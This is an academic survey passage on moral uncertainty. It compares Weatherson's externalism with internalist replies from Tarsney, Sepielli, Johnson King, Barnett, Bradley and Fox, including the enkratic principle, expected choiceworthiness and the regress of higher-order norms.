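Tarsney accepts that at least one norm is external, but he doesn't think it has to be a first-order one. He proposes the enkratic principle, which in its simplest form requires people to do what they believe they ought to do. That doesn't help people who are unsure what they ought to do, so Tarsney adopts a more general version from Ralph Wedgwood, on which people should maximize expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an option is how much reason there really is to choose it. This version is in effect Sepielli's rule, except that Tarsney treats it as a requirement of rationality that applies even to those who reject it.

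In Weatherson's example, then, the agent should choose D. What she should do still depends on her credences in X, Y and Z. It doesn't depend on her opinion of Lockhart's rule or of her compromise, so she never needs a third-order norm. (Tarsney uses this version mainly as an illustration. He prefers a principle that forbids an option only if some alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach some. Applied to the example in isolation, it would permit B, C and D alike, though he thinks it usually agrees closely with maximizing.)

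Sepielli's essay contains a challenge to this kind of view. An adviser called Tim recommends a second-order norm to someone in moral doubt. When she says she doubts the norm too, he replies that he has already told her what to do. But if Tim is willing to end the conversation there, why didn't he end it earlier by saying that morality already tells her what to do?

Tarsney answers that rationality is about coherence between a person's choices and her beliefs about her reasons, not her beliefs about rationality. He thinks being rational matters only so far as it helps her do what she has most reason to do. This reasoning is close to Weatherson's fetishism argument, with rationality in place of rightness. Tarsney admits that his view has a drawback, since it gives people no help with their doubts about rationality itself.

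Applying the rule could also restart the regress. The numbers in Weatherson's table assume that a unit of value is worth the same in every theory. If a unit in Z were worth only a tenth as much as a unit in X or Y, B would have an expected value of −0.8 and D would still have −1, so the agent should choose B. Someone who is unsure how to compare the theories seems to need a further norm. Tarsney suggests treating each possible scaling as a separate theory and averaging over them. This works only if every theory measures choiceworthiness on one common scale, which he finds plausible but is not entirely sure of.

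He gives two reasons for not making a first-order norm external instead. First, the enkratic principle plausibly follows from what it is to be a coherent agent, whereas utilitarianism doesn't. Second, first-order externalism conflicts with even the most modest enkratic principle. Suppose utilitarianism is the external norm, and a woman is justifiably certain that she has most reason to favor her friends and family. Favoring them would then be irrational, even though she is certain she has most reason to do it.

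Weatherson can reply by citing the case of Huck Finn, who believes he ought to turn Jim in. If Huck is sure enough of this, the enkratic principle requires him to do it. Tarsney can say that Huck was irrational to help Jim but did what he had most reason to do. If that is right, rationality doesn't look like the more important standard in Huck's case, and Weatherson's externalism is a claim about which standards are most important.

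Weatherson has also argued, in a debate about belief, that the first level is the natural place to stop. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (Weatherson 2013) discusses the view that a person who disagrees with an equally able and informed peer should move halfway toward the peer's opinion. Able philosophers disagree about this view, so it seems to require its own supporters to lose confidence in it. Adam Elga avoids this by exempting views about disagreement from the advice.

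Weatherson objects with a case in which everyone knows that a basket contains two apples, two oranges and no other fruit. One person thinks there are four pieces of fruit, and an equally confident peer thinks there are five. Two other people disagree about how the first two should respond. On Elga's approach, the person who counted four should become less confident, but the person with the correct theory of disagreement shouldn't. Weatherson thinks this is backwards, because the sum is obvious, unlike the theory.

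How well this applies to ethics depends on the case. It is more certain that torturing people for fun is wrong than that people should maximize expected choiceworthiness. But Zania's first-order question is hard, and Tarsney's principle may well be more certain than either of the theories she is torn between.

### Doubting whether moral doubt matters

Johnson King accepts Sepielli's rule but still suspects that externalism is true. She thinks the "should" in rules for morally uncertain people is a moral "should", so being unsure which rule is correct is a kind of moral uncertainty, and a good rule ought to cover it. For a long time she worried that the rule of maximizing expected moral value couldn't do this.

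In her example, an agent has credences of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in three moral theories and can choose among three acts, whose expected values are 7.2, 5.2 and 12.4. The agent also has a credence of 0.95 in the maximizing rule, 0.025 in the rule of following whichever theory she finds most probable, and 0.025 in externalism. To apply the maximizing rule one level up, she needs to know how good each act is under each of these three views. Under externalism, how good an act is depends on which moral theory is true. She doesn't know which one is, so she can't complete the calculation.

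Johnson King considers two ways around this. One is to ignore externalism, as some philosophers ignore the possibility that nothing has any moral value. But unlike that possibility, externalism implies that some of the acts are better than others, even though the agent can't tell which. The other is to work with the highest and lowest values that each act might have. This sometimes produces a ranking, but not always, because the ranges can overlap.

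Her solution is to divide externalism into several possibilities, one for each moral theory. The agent's credence that externalism and the first theory are both true is 0.025 × 0.6, or 0.015, and the other combinations get 0.005 each. (This assumes that externalism is no more likely on one theory than on another.) Each combination assigns definite values to the acts, so the agent can finish the calculation. The totals are 7.27, 5.17 and 12.14, and she should perform the third act. (The chapter prints 11.88 for the third total, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

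Suppose the agent's credences in the three theories are *a*, *b* and *c*, an act's values according to them are *m*, *n* and *o*, and her credence in externalism is *q*. On this method, externalism contributes *q*(*am* + *bn* + *co*) to the act's total, which is *q* times its ordinary expected value. The maximizing rule contributes her credence in that rule times the same expected value. So she could lower her credence in maximizing from 0.95 to 0.525 and raise her credence in externalism from 0.025 to 0.45 without changing any act's total. Johnson King concludes that people who maximize expected value can listen to arguments for externalism and carry on as before.

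This isn't an argument that externalism is false, and Johnson King grants that her method is unfair to externalism in one respect. Externalists think people should do what the true theory requires even if they give that theory no credence, but her method leaves out theories that get no credence. Weatherson's agent seems to be in this situation, since she divides all her credence among X, Y and Z and is convinced that A is horrible. Johnson King's method would never lead the agent to choose A.

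The method also relies on maximizing expected value at the higher level. A supporter of Lockhart's rule who had doubts about externalism would have no reason to average the values in this way. Johnson King has shown how someone who already accepts the maximizing rule at every level can deal with her doubts about externalism, but the agent in the four-option example could not decide whether to accept that rule.

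## Internalist replies that appeal to guidance

Weatherson presents much of the dispute as a disagreement over which analogy fits. His opponents think Martha's dinner is like Carla's cake, and he thinks it is more like Bob's visit to the gallery. In *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, Sepielli replies that this leaves out his main argument, which has always been about the need for guidance rather than the comparison with factual risk. So even if Weatherson were right about Martha's motives, he would still have to show that they count for more than the need for guidance.

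### Refusing to use a second-order norm

Suppose Zania accepts Weatherson's criticisms and refuses to use any second-order norm. She is still consciously unsure what to do, and she has to act. Sepielli asks what alternative would show better motives. If she simply goes ahead, she takes a leap of faith, which he thinks is reckless by her own standards and still implicitly relies on a second-order norm. Her choice is then whether to use such a norm openly or without thinking about it. Using it openly seems better, or at least no worse.

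If this is right, it weakens the fetishism argument. When people criticize a norm because of the motives of those who act on it, they usually mean that those people could have had better motives. Someone who acts on "do whatever's best for me" could have acted on "help the afflicted" instead, but Zania has no better motive available. Weatherson could say that her motives are bad whatever she does, just because she is in moral doubt, but then the fault lies in her doubt and not in the norm. Sepielli adds a thought experiment in which everyone necessarily always acts from fetishistic motives. That would be lamentable, but it wouldn't show that every practical norm is false.

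The weak point is the claim that a leap involves implicitly accepting a second-order norm. Suppose Zania looks at Vicky, finds she can't go through with the prank, and walks away. Sepielli can say that Zania implicitly accepted a norm for people in doubt. But an externalist can just as plausibly say that she implicitly accepted a first-order norm against using people, and her behavior fits both descriptions.

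### Stopping to think

Sepielli considers another argument more powerful. When the answer isn't obvious and there is no emergency, the right response to moral uncertainty is sometimes to stop and think about which view is correct. So moral uncertainty seems to affect what a person should do.

Weatherson agrees that moral deliberation is good practice, but he describes it as reconciling conflicting values to show that it needs no concern for rightness as such. In the passage from the 2014 paper that Sepielli quotes, he adds that people doing moral philosophy are often systematizing their values by asking whether values that look different have a common core. He thinks people doing either of these things are not trying to discover something about "this magical thing, the good".

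Sepielli thinks this answers the wrong question, because it shows at most that inquiry can have a respectable motive, and so that deliberating is sometimes the right thing to do. An externalist can accept that, since some people have false moral views and would correct them if they thought harder. Sepielli makes the stronger claim that deliberating is sometimes right because it is uncertain which view is correct, even for people whose views happen to be true. He gives the analogy of researchers who disagree about the health effects of DHA, a fatty acid. In one sense only those with the wrong view need to do more research, but in another sense they all do, because nobody has established what the effects are.

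MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord have a more precise case in *Moral Uncertainty*. Before Susan decides what to do with her vial, she can pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has reflected at length on how much a chimpanzee's welfare matters. It seems clear that she should buy it. But if only human welfare matters, then buying the letter and treating Anne is worse than just treating Anne. If chimpanzee welfare matters fully, then buying the letter and treating Charlotte is worse than just treating Charlotte. So buying the letter is not the best option on either theory, and someone who thinks Susan should simply do what the true theory requires can't explain why she should buy it. (She will forget the whole episode afterwards, so the letter has no later use.)

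An externalist could reply that Susan is also unsure what she will do, which is an ordinary factual uncertainty. Suppose that without the letter she is equally likely to give the whole vial to either patient, and that with it she is 90 percent likely to choose correctly. The letter then raises expected welfare from 75 to 95 if chimpanzee welfare matters fully, and from 25 to 45 if it doesn't matter at all. Either theory could then recommend buying the letter, and neither calculation uses the probability that the theory is true. However, this reply treats Susan's choice as something for her to predict, although it is up to her. It also gives someone who would choose correctly anyway no reason to deliberate, so it doesn't establish Sepielli's stronger claim.

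The letter case helps Sepielli, but MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord do not argue from guidance. Their two main motivations for norms about moral uncertainty are the analogy with factual uncertainty and a case about Jane, who is choosing between foie gras and vegetarian risotto. She would enjoy them equally, and she thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but isn't sure. The foie gras might be the morally worse choice and the risotto can't be, so it seems inappropriate for her to choose the foie gras.

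The book comes closest to the guidance argument in its introduction, which points out that people will not soon settle how to weigh future generations or distant strangers, and that "we still need to act now". This explains why people want guidance, but it doesn't show that a norm must provide guidance to be true. The book's proposal about the regress is also modest. It suggests that a person use the theory at the lowest level about which she isn't uncertain, and admits that this gives no answer to someone uncertain at every level. It also holds that any theory must apply to some people who doubt it, so its position is compatible with rejecting the strong guidance requirement.

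### The best try

Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, explains more fully why guidance matters. He is replying to Elizabeth Harman, who holds, like Weatherson, that what a person should do depends on the true moral theory and her beliefs about ordinary facts. Sepielli wants to do what he has objective reason to do. When he is unsure what that is, he may happen to do it, but he can't choose it as the act he has objective reason to do. He can only choose what looks like his best try. Second-order norms matter because they specify the best try. A norm that depends on which theory is true can't do this for Zania, because it leaves her unsure what to do, and Sepielli thinks an act can't be her best try unless she is sure that it is.

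This condition is demanding, and it brings back the regress, because Zania may be unsure of the second-order norms too. Sepielli answers that she could become sure which act to choose without becoming sure of any norm. In his example, he finds a theory that favors act A slightly more probable than one that favors act B, but more is at stake according to the second theory. Under one rule, he should follow the more probable theory and do A. Under a hedging rule, he should do B, and he is far more confident in the hedging rule.

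He then considers applying the same two approaches to his doubts about the rules. If he follows the more probable rule, he should hedge, and so he should do B. To hedge between the rules, he supposes that the first gives A a value of 10 and B a value of −10, and that the second reverses these values. If he were 80 percent confident in the second rule, B would have an expected value of 6 and A would have −6. He should therefore do B under both approaches.

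Sepielli admits that such agreement is harder to reach with more acts and more theories, but he thinks people usually consider only a few of each. He also suggests that guidance can be partial. If every norm at some level ranks A and B above C, a person who does A has guidance in preferring it to C but not to B.

This may amount to little. In Weatherson's four-option example, Lockhart's rule and Sepielli's agree only in ranking A last, and A is the right option.

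Another question is whose probabilities determine the best try. Harman imagines a father who refuses to teach his daughter to drive because he suspects that driving is inconsistent with women's proper role. If his own confidence settled the matter, his refusal might be right in one sense. Sepielli avoids this result by making rightness depend on how probable moral claims are, not on how confident the agent is in them, and he says that the probability of the father's claim is about zero. But if the father tried to apply Sepielli's norm, he would use his own higher estimate, refuse to teach his daughter, and not realize that he had misapplied the norm. So Sepielli has to give up some guidance to avoid endorsing the refusal.

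Sepielli accepts Weatherson's standard, on which acts are right or wrong relative to the true theory and the factual probabilities, but he adds a second kind of rightness that depends on the probabilities of moral theories. He thinks that neither kind outweighs the other and that an agent never has to choose between them. If she is certain of a theory, she does what it recommends, and if she isn't, only the second kind of rightness can guide her. Sepielli's view conflicts with Weatherson's about which standard is most important, but it is compatible with his claim that people are subject to an external one.

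### Frances and the three norms

Barnett asks in *Rational Moral Ignorance* whether norms that depend on rational moral belief are easier to follow than Weatherson's. He compares three norms that might apply to Frances, who rationally but falsely believes that lying is always wrong.

| Norm | What it requires | What Frances should do |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Do what you believe is right | Tell the truth |
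| Translucent | Do what it is rational for you to believe is right | Tell the truth |
| Opaque | Do what the true theory recommends, given your factual evidence | Lie |

The opaque norm is the kind Weatherson favors. The transparent norm is the easiest to follow, but few people on either side want it, since a sincere Nazi could conform to it. The translucent norm looks like a good compromise, because a person has to solve ethics to know what the opaque norm requires but only has to assess her evidence to apply the translucent one. (Sepielli's rule is different again. It would have Frances tell the truth only if her rational confidence in the ban on lying were high enough to outweigh the possible disaster. Barnett thinks his argument applies equally to that rule.)

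Barnett argues that this apparent advantage is hard to justify. He assumes that a followable norm must be one that people can fairly be expected to conform to. A high chance of success isn't enough. Someone told not to roll double six will succeed 35 times out of 36, but it would be unfair to expect her to succeed. He then reasons as follows:

1. A norm is trackable if there could be a person whose psychology made her certain to conform to it. Both norms pass. Opal, who cares only about welfare and autonomy, always conforms to the opaque norm if those are what matter. Someone who always believes what her evidence supports, and cares only about doing right, always conforms to the translucent norm.
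2. A norm is perfectly executable if anyone who does what she believes she is required to do is certain to conform to it. Both norms fail, since people can misjudge their evidence.
3. A norm is rationally executable if it is perfectly executable for anyone whose beliefs about what she is required to do are rational. The translucent norm passes, and Frances shows that the opaque norm fails.
4. But this difference matters only if people can follow the norms of rational belief. If the instructions for a norm were at the center of a maze, the norm would be hard to follow, however clear the instructions were.
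5. The norms of rational belief are not perfectly executable. They are not rationally executable either, if someone with rational beliefs about rationality can believe irrationally by acting on them.
6. If that can happen, the norms of rational belief are only trackable, like the opaque norm, and the translucent norm is no easier to follow than they are.

To show that it can happen, Barnett describes Emily, whose only goal is to believe rationally. Her epistemology professors, who are generally reliable, all independently tell her that it is irrational to be highly confident of a mathematical claim that one can't prove. They grant that trusting reliable sources leads to accurate beliefs, but say that doing so isn't rational. Emily rationally accepts this. She has always been confident of the Pythagorean theorem but has never learned to prove it, so she becomes less confident of it.

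Barnett thinks Emily should have stayed confident. From her own perspective the belief was probably accurate, and accuracy matters more than satisfying her theory of rationality. If so, it can be rational to believe something while believing that the belief is irrational, a combination called epistemic akrasia. Barnett agrees that akrasia is usually irrational, because an irrational belief is usually unlikely to be true, but on Emily's theory a belief can be irrational and still likely to be true.

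Some philosophers think epistemic akrasia is never rational. Michael Titelbaum, for example, argues from this premise that Emily could not rationally accept such a theory. Barnett describes this as something of a stalemate, since each of them starts by rejecting the other's conclusion. If Titelbaum is right, the translucent norm keeps its advantage.

An internalist could also accept everything about Emily but object to the demand for fairness. Barnett allows that people who try to follow the translucent norm might succeed more often than those who try to follow the opaque one. He dismisses this because of the dice example, but assessing evidence is unlike rolling dice, because taking care affects how well people do it. Cases like Emily's are also unusual. If a norm only has to help many people in moral doubt, as the weak version of the guidance requirement says, a higher success rate might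 be enough.

But it also matters what people succeed in doing. Frances could follow the translucent norm perfectly and get her friend killed.

### Some norm or other

Bradley defends internalism against the more general worry that people can't always tell what state their own minds are in. He grants that any norm for people in a particular mental state can sometimes fail to guide them, but he thinks that in every situation some internal norm will succeed, though not the same one every time.

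For example, someone who is only just cold may be unable to use the norm "if you are cold, you ought to dance". But she can tell that she isn't hot, so she can use the norm "if you are not hot, you may dance". Someone much colder can use the first norm.

Bradley then combines all such norms into what he calls the Uber-norm. It specifies how a person ought to respond to each total body of evidence she could know she has, so it always applies to her, even if she knows very little. She may not know which part applies, because she can know that she is cold without knowing that this is all she knows. Bradley thinks the Uber-norm can still guide her, just as rules of grammar guide speakers who can't state them.

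This is a reasonable answer to doubts about self-knowledge, but Zania knows that she is torn between two theories. She doesn't know which norm for people torn between those theories is true, and Lockhart and Sepielli disagree about that. The Uber-norm contains the correct answer, but so does "follow the true theory".

Bradley's internalism is also broader than the view Weatherson opposes in ethics. If evidence consists of mental states, the norm "don't add the syrup if your evidence suggests it might be arsenic" is internal in Bradley's sense. But this norm doesn't depend on Carla's moral beliefs, and Weatherson accepts it.

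Bradley's account of implicit guidance even helps the externalist. He thinks Huckleberry Finn, for example, is guided by the true moral rules while believing that he should turn Jim in. An internalist who uses this idea to defend the Uber-norm can't also insist that a norm guides only those who know it is true.

### Guidance some of the time

The weakest guidance premise, that a normative theory can sometimes correctly guide action, comes from Fox's *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance* (2019, Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy). Fox's target is objectivism, the view that what people ought to do depends on all the facts, including those they have no way of knowing. In his main example, a doctor called Jill has strong evidence that pill A will cure her patient and pill B will kill him, but the reverse is true. Objectivists say that she ought to prescribe B.

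Fox argues that if objectivism were true, no theory could correctly guide anyone. On his account, a person is guided by a theory only if they believe that some consideration is a decisive reason to act, and believe this for the reason the theory gives. Someone who repays a loan because God commands people to keep their promises is not guided by Kant's theory, even if that theory also requires repayment. Fox then argues that objectivists about action must be objectivists about belief. They must hold that the only reason to believe a claim is that it is true, since on their view evidence makes no difference to whether a belief is permissible. But people can't base a moral belief directly on its truth, because they have to rely on evidence or on what seems evident to them. So they can never hold moral beliefs for the right reason, and no theory can guide them.

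This argument doesn't refute Weatherson, because he isn't an objectivist in Fox's sense. He thinks Carla must not add the syrup even though it is harmless, and by the same reasoning Jill should prescribe pill A. He can also accept that evidence gives people reasons for their moral beliefs, and that Frances's belief is rational although it is false.

Weatherson can easily accept the first premise too. If utilitarianism is true, a utilitarian who believes it for good reasons and acts on it gets guidance from the norm that Weatherson thinks applies to her. Fox even allows that theories may never guide people who act in ignorance, so his premise doesn't require any guidance for Zania. An internalist needs the stronger premise that norms must guide people in moral doubt, which is much closer to Sepielli's.

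However, one of Fox's supporting arguments creates a problem for Weatherson. Fox objects to combining an evidence-based standard for belief with a fact-based standard for action. On that combination, Jill ought to believe that she ought to prescribe pill A but ought not to intend to prescribe it, so she is irrational if she meets both standards. Frances is in a similar position on Weatherson's view. Her evidence supports the belief that she ought to tell the truth, but she ought to lie, so she can meet both standards only by acting against her own rational judgment.

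Emily's case makes this somewhat easier to accept, since she seems to reason well if she keeps a belief she rationally regards as irrational. But Emily can explain that she cares more about accuracy. Frances could only say that she wanted her friend to live, which Weatherson would consider a good enough reason.
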